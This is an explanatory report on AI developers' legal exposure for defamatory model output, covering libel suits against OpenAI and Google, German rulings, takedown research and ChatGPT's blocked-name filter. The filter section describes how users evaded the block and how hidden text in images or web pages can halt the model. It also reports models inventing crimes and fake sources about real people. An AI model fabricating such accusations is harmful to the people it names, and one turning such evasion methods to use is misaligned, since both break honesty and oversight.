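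Google catches some of these schemes. When someone falsely claimed to own the copyright in Volokh's article about takedown fraud, Google left the article in its search results, as he reported on The Volokh Conspiracy. Google also sued two men, accusing them in its *Complaint* (2023) of sending fraudulent notices to remove hundreds of thousands of competitors' web addresses from Google's results. A judge ruled for Google by default the following year and barred the men from abusing its services, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns*. Google can afford an occasional lawsuit, but the companies that Urban and colleagues interviewed generally thought such suits were too slow and expensive to be worthwhile.

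Under the right to be forgotten, people in the European Union can ask a search engine to stop showing certain pages in the results for their name, without needing a lawyer or a fake copyright claim. The Stanford list cites press coverage suggesting that most of these requests come from people who are not public figures. This is some evidence that legal protection doesn't inevitably go to prominent people, since ordinary people will apparently use a system that is free.

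Google also rejects some of these requests. Relatively few of the people it turns down take their case to a data protection authority, and when they do, the authority often agrees with Google. Google is probably more willing to refuse because a regulator can review the decision before it costs the company much money.

### Who contests a removal

The DMCA relies on users to correct companies' mistakes by sending counter-notices, but users almost never send them. Only one of the companies and copyright owners that Urban and colleagues interviewed received more than a handful of counter-notices a year, and many received none. *Facts and Where to Find Them* cites figures from the American film industry's trade association showing eight counter-notices for about 25 million web addresses.

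A very low rate of counter-notices is not surprising in itself, because most people who share pirated films have no defence to offer. Search engines, which receive most of the notices that researchers have studied, also have no duty to tell a website's owner about a complaint. But some people with a good case may be afraid to respond, because a counter-notice gives the complainant their name and address. One company had seen allegedly abusive former husbands file copyright complaints to find out where their ex-wives lived.

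Jon Penney, a legal scholar, surveyed 1,296 people in 2019 about how they would react to a takedown notice. According to the Stanford list, only 34% said they would challenge a removal they believed was wrong. Women and people with strong privacy concerns were less willing to do so. Three-quarters of respondents said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online afterwards.

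Penney's scenarios were hypothetical, and people may be less timid in practice. In a survey by the French culture ministry, 58% of people whose uploads had been blocked had challenged the most recent decision, and 56% of those challenges succeeded, so roughly a third of the blocked users got their material back. The simplest explanation for the difference is that clicking an appeal button on a video site is less frightening than sending a formal legal document, but the surveys also asked about different kinds of removal.

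Some behavioural evidence suggests that takedowns discourage people from posting. Researchers at the Citizens and Technology Lab and Citizen Lab found that nearly 10,000 Twitter accounts posted 3.2% fewer tweets after receiving copyright complaints. The researchers did not look at what the tweets said, so some of the missing posts may have been further infringements.

### Evidence that companies remove too little

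The person who wrote the Stanford list used to handle removals at Google and acknowledges that many researchers in this field are academics or advocates with a particular interest in free expression. Copyright owners and people who have been defamed have produced much less research, and hardly anyone has measured how often companies leave unlawful material up after a valid complaint.

The limited evidence available suggests that this is common. Erickson and Kretschmer describe an experiment in which Maayan Perel and Niva Elkin-Koren uploaded specially made clips and images to Israeli sites and then sent takedown notices. Only half of the video sites and 12.5% of the image sites removed infringing material after a notice. Some of the sites also removed material that did not infringe.

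The larger Israeli study found a similar problem. At least 88% of the genuine copyright requests identified clearly infringing material, and only 5% probably targeted lawful material. Google removed its links to the infringing pages, but in 85% of cases the material was still on the page, where anyone who knew the address could find it.

Companies can also reject most complaints even when the penalties for leaving material up are severe. Germany's 2017 NetzDG law required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines that could reach tens of millions of euros. In the first half of 2018, Facebook removed 21.2% of the posts that people complained about, YouTube 27.1% and Twitter 10.8%, although critics had expected mass deletions. These rates don't show whether the companies removed the right posts, and a company can delete lawful material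 under its own rules without counting it as a legal removal. Still, the rates would have been much higher if the companies had simply done whatever complainants asked.

Erickson and Kretschmer conclude that the potential for abuse of copyright takedowns is real but "likely over-stated," and that the system broadly works. *Facts and Where to Find Them* describes over-removal as a constant by-product of such systems, with examples that include journalism, scientific reporting and videos of police brutality in Ecuador. Both can be right, because most notices concern straightforward piracy and removal is usually correct, but companies often comply with bad notices too. An AI developer that receives a dubious complaint from a politician is dealing with a bad notice, so the fact that most copyright notices are valid should do little to reassure its users.

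### What carries over to AI models

A developer that receives a letter about a disputed business deal is likely to know as little about the facts as the Dutch providers knew about Dekker's copyright. The best comparison is probably with the smaller companies that Urban and colleagues interviewed, rather than with Google, whose software handles millions of requests a day. Staff at the smaller companies read each notice, as a developer's lawyers presumably can, and most still removed material when in doubt.

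The DMCA protects companies that comply with it from potentially ruinous damages, but blocking a name gives an AI developer no such immunity for what its model has already generated. A defamation plaintiff also has a lot to prove. A weak letter threatening a defamation suit should therefore worry a developer less than a weak copyright notice worries a web host. But such a letter is easier to send, because the lawyer doesn't have to make any of the formal declarations that the DMCA requires.

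A web host can't rewrite a customer's post, so it usually has to either leave the post up or take it down. An AI developer can also try to correct its model's output. The takedown studies didn't measure how often companies would correct a statement if they could, so they may make AI developers look more inclined towards silence than they are.

In other respects the comparison probably understates the problem. Every takedown affects the person who posted the material, who knows something about the facts and may be angry enough to appeal. Such appeals seem to make companies more careful, as Fiala and Husovec found in a laboratory experiment. When a model stops discussing a councillor, no outside author loses any work. A local reporter whose accurate story used to inform the model's answers will probably never find out, and the user who gets the refusal can't file a counter-notice.

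A takedown also tends to affect one page or link, and other copies often survive, as they did in Israel. But a block on a name applies to every future answer, including those about things the person has not done yet. The nearest precedent is the automated filtering that some large platforms use to stop copyrighted material from reappearing. Among the YouTube parodies that had disappeared by 2016, researchers attributed about five times as many removals to automated blocking as to manual requests. Because a name filter matches only a name, rather than a particular recording or film as those filters do, it is inherently prone to the mistake that caught *The House of Usher*.

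## What courts have decided about false statements by AI

Developers have few rulings to help them judge how much to fear a complaint. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) counts nine libel claims over AI output brought in US courts by June 2026. Some of these left the courts before a judge had decided anything important. According to a survey by the law firm Haynes Boone, one against Microsoft went to arbitration, and Meta settled another with Robby Starbuck. Most of the existing decisions come from an early stage, when a judge decides only whether a case can continue, but developers can still learn from them which complaints are likely to become expensive.

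### OpenAI's victory in Georgia

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT answered that the suit accused Mark Walters of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Walters, who hosts two nationally syndicated radio programmes, had nothing to do with the suit, and ChatGPT had made up the accusation.

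Riehl was well placed to doubt the accusation. He sat on the foundation's board, had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors and knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025), he worked out within an hour and a half that the accusation was false.

Walters still sued OpenAI for defamation, and in November 2023 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County refused in January 2024, in a one-paragraph *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff’s Amended Complaint* that gives no reasons. The two sides then had to exchange evidence. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide.

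Cason held that ChatGPT's answer had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Such a reader had seen repeated warnings and knew that ChatGPT sometimes gave "flat-out fictional responses." The version Riehl used also had a cutoff date earlier than the lawsuit it was supposed to summarise. Riehl did not believe the answer, which Cason considered decisive. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes much of her reasoning.

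This part of the ruling depends heavily on who read the answer. If a radio station deciding whether to renew Walters's contract had asked the same question, it might have had no way to check the answer and no particular reason to doubt it.

Walters also failed to prove that OpenAI was at fault. He argued that the company was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing it would hallucinate. Cason wrote that this theory would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been, and that this would no longer be negligence. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently. OpenAI's expert described the company's efforts to reduce errors as "industry-leading," and Walters did not call anyone to contradict this.

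The court treated Walters as a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice rather than just negligence. OpenAI had prepared for this ruling in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), which opens its statement of facts with a section on Walters's national fame. In a passage that the think tank AEI quotes, Cason found no evidence that "anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that this particular answer would probably be false.

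Walters also could not recover any money. He conceded at his deposition that the answer had caused him no losses. He could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, as the ABA Journal reports.

A letter to OpenAI might have improved Walters's position. It would have given him a chance at punitive damages, and if ChatGPT had then repeated the accusation to someone else, OpenAI would have found it harder to argue that nobody could have known. But the answer he sued over would still have reached only one sceptical reader.

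AEI expects the ruling to encourage other developers to work on accuracy, because OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucinations helped it win. That seems plausible for large companies. The post on Eric Goldman's blog points out that OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard, so it will always meet it, while a smaller developer may not. Disputes over the standard also tend to be expensive.

OpenAI's win was expensive too. By the blog's count, OpenAI had at least six defence lawyers from three firms, and by its guess, at least two of them charged more than $2,000 an hour. At $2,000 an hour, 100 hours of one lawyer's time costs $200,000, the figure that the earlier calculations used for an entire claim against a local official. OpenAI won more than eighteen months after it moved to dismiss the case, even though the plaintiff admitted that he had lost nothing.

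### Starbuck's letters to Google

Starbuck's case against Google also involves a public figure and invented accusations, but he had been complaining for nearly two years before he sued. The facts come from his complaint. Adams had to accept them as true at this stage and made clear she was not vouching for them.

In December 2023 Starbuck learned that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a notorious white supremacist and would argue for his execution if asked. He asked for a correction in a post on X that tagged Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A Google employee contacted him the same day, and they exchanged e-mails. In February 2024 Starbuck posted again and tagged a senior director in Google's AI divisions, who then began following his account. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help him without success and had resigned.

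Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck dated 31 July and 12 August 2025. The lawsuit concerns 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made after that, between 14 August and 17 October. Nine concern sexual assault or other sexual misconduct, in two cases against a minor. Four place him at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Others involve abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist, a false claim of military service, and a guilty plea after shooting a man in the leg. Starbuck says the tools generated fake sources for the accusations. Google has not argued that any of the 22 statements is true.

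Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not shown actual malice or who received the statements, and had not alleged the kind of harm required by law in Tennessee, where he lives. For the purposes of the motion, Google accepted that AI output can be defamatory. Adams rejected all of Google's arguments on 24 July 2026.

The main reason is that a plaintiff in Delaware has to show very little at this stage. A claim goes ahead if the plaintiff could possibly succeed, even if success is unlikely, and the judge has to resolve every doubt in the plaintiff's favour. In *Can AI Libel You?*, Volokh and Bambauer discuss the case and point out how permissive these rules are.

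The ruling on publication shows how lenient the standard is. Starbuck alleges that 2,843,917 people received falsehoods about him, a figure he got from Google's AI. Google objected that he was relying on a statement from a system that he says routinely produces falsehoods. Adams answered that the figure might be correct, and that she could not assume otherwise in Google's favour. Starbuck also mentioned two people who had asked him about things they had read, and Adams did not yet require him to name them.

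Adams took the same approach to an even stranger allegation, that Google's AI had admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. She would not rule out that the system could examine its own programming (Claims Journal, 2026). Neither admission is likely to prove reliable, because chatbots do not normally have access to records of what other users saw, and they often go along with whatever a question suggests.

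The letters are more serious. Adams said one way Starbuck might prove actual malice is if the letters identified the same false statements and reached the people who police the system's output, and those people did nothing although they could have fixed the problem. It is unknown whether any of this happened. Neither side showed the letters to the court, so Adams did not even know which statements they mentioned.

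Google argued that notifying its lawyers was different from notifying its engineers. Adams was not persuaded, because many people work together to run such a tool and the lawyers might be among those responsible. She also considered the earlier posts on X, although they concerned Bard and statements outside the lawsuit. She reasoned that Google had since merged Bard into Gemini, which might share Bard's faults.

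Google relied on OpenAI's victory over Walters, but Judge Adams found that the cases differed. Judge Cason had ruled for OpenAI after both sides produced evidence, while Google wanted to win before producing any. Starbuck says he repeatedly told Google about the problem, whereas Walters had never told OpenAI about one. Delaware law also doesn't require the recipient of a false statement to have believed it.

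Adams held that emotional distress was enough to show harm under either state's law. Starbuck says he fears that someone will attack him or his family over crimes he did not commit, and that this fear worsened after the political commentator Charlie Kirk was assassinated. Someone was arrested over a threat to kill Starbuck, which gives the fear some support but doesn't show that the threat was connected to Google.

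Starbuck is still far from winning. No court has found that the statements are false, that anyone besides Starbuck received the 22 statements he listed, or that a person at Google knew about them. At trial, he will need clear and convincing evidence of actual malice. His own lawyer acknowledged that the two people who approached him will probably have to testify. But Google now faces discovery, and its internal messages about Starbuck's letters may be the most important documents in the case.

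The ruling also matters to other developers because many American technology firms, including Google, are Delaware companies. People can sue them there without living in the state, as Starbuck did.

### Keene and Wolf River

Another case suggests that Delaware's rules were not the only reason for Starbuck's success. James Keene, an author and television producer whose story Apple TV dramatised in *Black Bird*, says he once worked for the FBI. He sued in Illinois, and the case moved to federal court, where a claim has to be plausible and not merely possible. Judge Thomas Durkin nevertheless allowed part of the case to go ahead in September 2026.

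According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews said he was serving a life sentence without parole, citing a Wikipedia article that did not say this. He alleges that they later added that he had murdered three women. In *Black Bird*, Keene has to win the trust of a suspected serial killer in prison, so the software may have confused the two men.

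Keene says he complained to Google twice that May and again after 27 June, and that Google apologised privately for an unknown error by its AI. Durkin treated him as a limited public figure, meaning one whose fame relates to a particular subject, so he has to prove actual malice. Keene's lawyers rely mainly on what Google knew. In the amended complaint, filed on 14 October 2026, they accuse Google of failing for seventeen months to take reasonable steps to correct the misinformation. They ask for at least $2.5 million on the first page and what looks like $250 million further on.

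The newer examples in the complaint show why one correction may not end a dispute. The claim that Keene was serving a life sentence allegedly appeared again in an AI Overview on 15 June 2026, more than a year after he first complained. The complaint also cites a July Overview that called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and September Overviews that described him as a former drug kingpin and referred to a weapons conspiracy. Keene objects that he never sold guns, was never charged with a gun crime and was never a kingpin. A court may find these later statements harder to judge than an invented triple murder, since they seem to exaggerate his own past rather than attribute someone else's to him.

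The two lawsuits that Volokh counted as the eighth and ninth are also about exaggeration. The plaintiffs say that an AI overstated allegations in real documents. One of the suits involves Sergii Grybniak, whom the Securities and Exchange Commission had charged. The Volokh Conspiracy observes that newspapers face this kind of claim all the time.

These suits could affect lawful answers more than the hallucination cases do. Users lose nothing when a developer removes a murder that its model invented. But regulators' charges are public information that an investor might badly want, and a summary of them can get the substance right but the emphasis wrong. A developer that finds it hard to get the emphasis right could stop its model from summarising accusations against named people at all.

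Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Isanti, Minnesota, may have the strongest claim for damages. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the company's sales staff noticed late in 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers explained that they had seen in a Google search that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued Wolf River.

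If the company can prove this, it has most of what Walters lacked, because the readers were strangers who believed what they read and took their business elsewhere. A local contractor is also less likely than a national broadcaster to count as a public figure. If it doesn't count as one, it might only have to show that Google was negligent.

The litigation between Wolf River Electric and Google has so far been about which court should hear it. Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) came with a letter that put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. Google wanted to move the case to federal court, which large companies are generally thought to prefer, partly because they worry about local bias. Federal law gives a defendant 30 days to move a case once it is clear that the case qualifies. In January 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled that the letter had made this clear from the start and that Google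 had missed the deadline, according to Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026).

Wolf River's suit therefore went back to a Minnesota state court. The January ruling did not address whether Google had defamed anyone, and there seems to have been no reported decision on that question since. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that Google would have been entitled to a federal court if it had asked in time. Google lost that advantage because it acted too slowly on a letter.

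### The German rulings

On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I went further than any of these American judges and held Google directly liable for false and defamatory statements in AI Overviews (case 26 O 869/26). It ordered Google to stop making them. Each breach of the order can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or detention, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*.

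Google had argued that users know better than to trust AI blindly and can check an Overview against the sources it links to. The court rejected this argument, reasoning that an Overview combines and rewrites material from several pages into new statements, which Google presents as its own. In this case, the linked pages did not support the accusations, so anyone who checked them would have discovered the error. But the court did not think that a reader's ability to check relieved Google of responsibility.

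Because the court treated the statements as Google's own, a plaintiff may be able to get an injunction over an AI Overview without notifying Google first. German courts have generally held a search engine responsible for what other people's websites say only after someone has alerted it to a clear violation, but a company is responsible for its own statements from the start. The Munich plaintiffs did send Google a cease-and-desist letter, and Google did not respond, according to the trade magazine Security Management.

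The court also refused to protect the Overviews as opinions, because an algorithm rather than a person had produced them. American defendants are much better protected, since a public figure who sues them has to prove actual malice however the statement was produced.

The court ordered Google to pay 80% of the costs and each of the two plaintiffs to pay 10%. German courts divide costs roughly according to how much each side won, so the plaintiffs probably asked for somewhat more than they got. Google said that the decision was not final and that it would appeal.

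Google won an earlier case in September 2025, when the Frankfurt Regional Court refused to grant an injunction to a doctors' association that objected to an AI Overview about penis-lengthening surgery. The association relied on competition law, and nobody's reputation was at stake. The court accepted that a false Overview could in principle be unlawful but found that this one was not false when read as a whole, so the two decisions don't contradict each other.

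An order like the one from Munich changes a developer's calculations more than an ordinary lawsuit does. Suppose users ask about one of the plaintiffs 10,000 times a year and the model repeats the forbidden statement once in every 2,000 answers. That would be five breaches a year, with a maximum total penalty of €1.25 million. A court would be unlikely to impose the maximum for a first lapse, and some breaches would go unnoticed. But even a single fine of €10,000 is many times the $600 that blocking a moderately well-known name cost in the earlier example.

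Blocking a name would be even less of a loss for Google, because it can turn off the AI Overview for that name and still show ordinary search results. Users would lose only the summary. A company that offers only a chatbot has no comparable substitute to give them.

### What a warning is worth

Nearly every AI product carries a notice that it can make mistakes. If courts accepted such notices as a full defence, developers would have little legal reason to block their models' answers, since a warning is easy to add and removes no information. According to the post on Eric Goldman's blog, lawsuits of this kind would then be pointless.

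Courts have not gone that far. Cason gave considerable weight to OpenAI's warnings, but the reader in her case had seen them many times and took them seriously. Adams refused to consider Google's warnings yet, because she did not know their wording or prominence, or whether people who asked about Starbuck had seen them. Law360 (2026) reported in January that Google argued in Keene's case that ordinary users would not take an AI Overview as fact because of the disclaimers. Durkin found that the parties disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared, and left the matter for later. The Munich court rejected the argument about disclaimers outright.

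Part of the difference may come from the products. People who open ChatGPT have chosen to ask a chatbot, and they have probably seen it make a mistake. An AI Overview appears above the results of an ordinary Google search, which people have used to look up facts for decades. Some may not notice that an AI wrote the text, let alone read the small print about its accuracy.

If Wolf River's account is right, its customers are the best evidence on this point so far. They apparently cancelled large purchases because of what they had read in an AI Overview, which nobody would do if they thought of it as a rough starting point. But there are only a handful of these customers, and their explanations are reported by Wolf River, which is suing for $24.7 million.

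A warning is likely to help a developer most when it is conspicuous and the reader is experienced, and much less when the answer looks like a search result. In the United States, a warning will probably not get a case dismissed early unless the judge can see exactly what users saw. Otherwise, the developer has to pay for discovery to find out whether its warning was good enough.

### What changes once someone complains

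The American cases differ most in what the company knew. OpenAI won partly because nobody there could have known about the answer Riehl received. Starbuck's and Keene's claims, which allege that Google knew about the false statements and carried on, have survived so far. When Starbuck sued, The Volokh Conspiracy explained that the company itself must have known, since the software's own state of mind is irrelevant.

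A complaint made before a lawsuit makes the suit more expensive, even if the plaintiff eventually loses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a suit costs a developer $50,000 if a judge dismisses it early and $1 million if it goes to discovery. If one suit in five gets past dismissal without an earlier complaint, and four in five do with one, the complaint raises the average cost from $240,000 to $810,000.

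For someone with a 20% chance of suing in a given year, this would raise the maximum number of queries at which a block still saves money from about 4.8 million a year to about 16 million, again assuming one cent per answer and $500 for the block. Developers would then have a reason to block people considerably better known than a local official, provided those people have complained.

The legal risk a complaint creates for a developer depends on which statements courts decide it covers. A model generates each answer anew, so the statement someone sues over rarely matches the one they complained about word for word. Courts could hold that a letter about a false murder conviction shows that the developer knew about that falsehood but no others. The developer could then protect itself by correcting that claim, and the letter would add no risk to anything else its model says about the person.

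Alternatively, courts could hold that a letter puts the developer on notice that its model is generally unreliable about the person. Every later error about them would then look reckless, including errors that nobody had mentioned. The only sure way to avoid such errors would be to block the person's name.

Adams has not chosen between these readings. She outlined a scenario in which Starbuck's letters identified the same statements he is suing over, which fits the narrower reading. But she also let him rely on posts about different statements by an older chatbot. Keene's case may produce a clearer answer, because his recent examples include new falsehoods as well as a repeat of the original.

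A developer that tries to fix the problem and fails should be in a better position than one that ignores it. Actual malice requires serious doubt about the truth of a statement, and a company that honestly believes it has corrected an error does not have such doubt when the error returns. Cason also counted OpenAI's general efforts to reduce hallucinations in its favour. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have fixed its system, and Adams replied only that no binding precedent required Starbuck to do so in his complaint. The difficulty of correcting a model could still be a good defence at trial, but relying on it is risky because the developer would have to go to trial to use it.

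AI companies face legal risk even from people who never complained to them. A private person or small business may win by proving negligence, which doesn't require a prior complaint. In Germany, the Munich decision may make Google liable for false AI Overviews about people who have never contacted it. But the best-known American plaintiffs may have a case only if they complained first, and Georgia's rule on punitive damages gives anyone planning to sue there another reason to write to the company before suing.

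Complaining is easy, which makes the system less unfair than it might be. Keene apparently got an apology without a lawsuit, and an ordinary person can send a similar message. But a message from someone who will obviously never sue adds little to the expected cost of leaving the answer unchanged.

### Who sues

The four main American cases are listed here roughly from the most to the least prominent plaintiff.

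| Plaintiff | Prominence | Product | Notice before suing | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robby Starbuck | National activist; public figure | Google's Bard, Gemini and related tools | Posts on X, e-mails and two letters | Motion to dismiss denied, July 2026 |
| Mark Walters | National radio host; public figure | ChatGPT | No request for a correction | OpenAI won, May 2025 |
| James Keene | Author and television producer; limited public figure | AI Overviews | Complaints in May and June 2025 | Part of the case survived, September 2026; amended in October |
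| Wolf River Electric | Regional solar contractor | Google's AI search answers | A damages letter came with the lawsuit | Returned to state court, January 2026 |

Three of the four are public figures of some kind, and the fourth is a business that says it lost millions of dollars in a year. In a similar Canadian case, the musician Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over an AI Overview that falsely tied him to criminal offences. Search Engine Journal reports that in the suit he blames the Overview for a cancelled concert, and that the false summary no longer appears.

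The nine American claims do not establish that AI mostly defames prominent people. Models may say more about prominent people because users ask about them more often, but models also have far more reliable text about them to draw on. Someone who appears in only a few documents is probably easier to confuse with a namesake. Nobody knows how many such errors occur, and nine claims is a tiny number for products that so many people use.

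The plaintiffs differ from other victims in ways that have little to do with how badly a false statement hurt them. Starbuck has many followers who might tell him what an AI has said about him, and Wolf River had sales staff who could ask lost customers why they left. A job applicant whose prospective employer reads a false summary will usually hear only that someone else got the job. Lawyers also prefer cases with large damages or a good chance of publicity.

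Prominent people sue even though the law makes it harder for them to win. Walters sued with no losses to recover and without having asked for a correction, while Wolf River waited until it could point to cancelled contracts. A developer that looked only at its lawsuits would learn a lot about its model's errors about broadcasters and activists, but almost nothing about the errors that led other people to lose a job or a tenancy.

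## What developers do after a complaint

Before a complaint can change a model's answers about someone, an employee has to read it, check that the model really produces the false statement, and choose a remedy. Developers publish very little about this process. Much of what outsiders know comes from incidents in late 2024, when a few names made ChatGPT stop responding.

### The names ChatGPT would not produce

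In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not produce the name "David Mayer." It displayed an error message and ended the chat. They soon found five more names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

ChatGPT falsely described Hood, an Australian mayor, as having gone to prison for bribery. He had in fact exposed corporate misconduct. In 2023 he gave OpenAI 28 days to fix the problem or face a defamation suit. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), OpenAI agreed that April to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT instead blocked his whole name, which a reader of the technology blog Techdirt noticed about a month after the threat.

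Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, had a similar grievance but made no such threat. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him, set on a trip to Alaska that never happened, and cited a *Washington Post* article that does not exist. He wrote about this publicly in April 2023. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) says he did not sue, that OpenAI never contacted him, and that he had assumed the company would correct the error. Instead, people who asked ChatGPT about him got an error message for more than a year.

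Scorza is an Italian data protection regulator who publicised his own GDPR requests to OpenAI. OpenAI probably blocked his name in response, but it has not confirmed this. No one has found a complaint by Faber, an anchor on the American business channel CNBC. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* includes a guess that he also made a GDPR request, and Turley supposes that ChatGPT had generated false stories about everyone on the list, but neither gives any evidence about Faber.

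Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, never objected to anything ChatGPT wrote about him, but OpenAI blocked his name. He asked the company why and described its answer in an article for *The Atlantic*, reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025). OpenAI had apparently spot-checked the names of a few professors around 2023, and the checker found enough invented material about him to add him to its list of blocked names. He may have received a fuller answer than the others because he had met some of OpenAI's staff at academic workshops and the company supports a data project he directs.

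OpenAI said that a tool had wrongly flagged Mayer's name for privacy protection, and removed it from the list within days. Some users had suspected a connection with David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family, but there was no evidence for this. Others thought of a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023. He had spent his last years dealing with blocked payments and ruined travel plans because a Chechen rebel had used his name as an alias. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) reports that OpenAI would not say whether the alias had anything to do with the error.

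Of the six, only Hood publicly threatened to sue, and only Scorza publicised a formal privacy request. Mark Walters was not on the list, although his lawsuit against OpenAI was still going on at the time. When Ars Technica tried his name, ChatGPT answered normally. If OpenAI had simply blocked everyone who posed a legal risk, Walters should have been among the first.

### How the filter works

OpenAI has not published the filter's design, but users' tests suggest that it works roughly like this:

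1. The model starts to generate an answer, and the app displays the text as it arrives.
2. Separate software compares the text with a list of names.
3. If it finds a match, the app cuts off the answer and shows an error message.
4. The user cannot continue the chat. Entrepreneur found that the only option left was to regenerate the answer, which produced the same error.

The timing of ChatGPT's interruptions is good evidence that the filter is separate from the model. Zittrain found that ChatGPT sometimes stopped just before his name and sometimes a few syllables into it. One theory is that the filter runs while ChatGPT is answering, because checking each answer before showing it would slow the service for everyone. ChatGPT also worked normally if it included his middle initial, or if he told it to write "banana" instead of his name.

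The filter seems to check what the model writes as well as what the user types. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the error appeared when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left, even though only the answer would have contained the forbidden name.

A filter like this matches a string of letters regardless of whom they refer to or whether the sentence is true. When Zittrain asked ChatGPT who had founded the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, it named two of his colleagues and left him out. When he pressed it for more, it stopped, although nothing in the answer was defamatory.

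Anyone who shares a listed name has the same problem. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. Hundreds or thousands of people probably have that name, and none of them had a say in the filter. The filter also misses the intended person if a user adds a middle initial.

The filter also gives outsiders a way to disrupt ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in faint lettering on an image of a maths equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image, and a user who had not spotted the lettering would not have known why. A website owner could also add a listed name to a page to stop ChatGPT from reading it.

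None of this changes the model itself. The block protected the people on the list in the consumer app, where they and the press were most likely to look, but it did not apply to OpenAI's developer interface, which other companies use to build products on the same models. Someone using one of those products could still have received a false story about Hood. Turley recalls that another company's product, Microsoft's Bing, repeated the harassment story about him in 2023, when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

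### What Ars Technica and Techdirt disagree about

Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, claimed in its headline to know why the names broke ChatGPT. Techdirt called this claim false and said he was speculating like everyone else. Edwards replied in the comments on Techdirt's post that the filter dated from the settlement with Hood in April 2023 and existed to stop ChatGPT from inventing things about people. He added that OpenAI read his articles and had not disputed this.

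OpenAI's silence proves little, especially since it had not answered his request for comment. His article is also more cautious than his reply, saying that the first filter "possibly" appeared in April 2023 and that the other names are likely there because of complaints. But Techdirt isn't neutral about the motive either, since its headline says OpenAI hard-coded the blocks to avoid nuisance threats.

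Two weeks later, Zittrain's article settled part of the dispute. OpenAI told him that the filter was a patch from early 2023, that it covered a "tiny number" of names, and that names could be on it because of privacy requests or persistent hallucinations. This supports Edwards on the date and purpose, but not the idea that every name was there because of a complaint, since Zittrain had not made one and OpenAI attributed Mayer's inclusion to a mistake. OpenAI has never publicly said that Hood's threat prompted the first block, although the timing makes this likely.

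An OpenAI spokesman told The New York Times that ChatGPT may withhold information about people "to protect their privacy." That explanation fits Scorza's case better than Turley's, since Turley wanted a correction and complained when he disappeared from ChatGPT's answers. The explanation is also compatible with fear of legal action, because European regulators can fine companies that mishandle personal data.

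OpenAI also told Zittrain that it planned to build something more refined. In April 2025 the conservative advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2025) asked ChatGPT about Turley and still got the error message. The group saw this as political censorship. Turley doubts that OpenAI was retaliating against him, and the false story from 2023 is a simpler explanation. Nobody appears to have published a test since, so it is unclear whether the filters still exist in late 2026. A new model would not by itself remove them, because they are outside the model.

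### Private people and European regulators

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. He has never faced a criminal charge. The answer got his home town and the number and sex of his children right, so a neighbour might well have believed it.

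Holmen contacted OpenAI and received a "template-answer," according to the complaint that the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed for him with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. The group asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about him, and suggested a fine. It also asked for a temporary restriction on the use of his data during the investigation, but not for a permanent block on his name.

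By then ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that noyb attributed this to the chatbot's new ability to search the web. Holmen seems to have benefited from an improvement OpenAI made for all its users rather than from a response to his complaint.

The complaint has produced no decision, and noyb (2025) still listed it as pending in November 2026, twenty months after filing it. Norway's authority passed it to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which deals with OpenAI because the company has an office in Dublin. noyb had tried to prevent this, arguing that the Dublin staff mostly worked in sales and had no real say over the model. It is also unresolved whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data, a question Jansen raises in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*. If such a statement isn't personal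 data, the GDPR's accuracy rule does not apply to it.

Other complaints have also moved slowly. TechCrunch's *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations* (2025) reports that Poland's regulator had been investigating one since September 2023 without reaching a decision.

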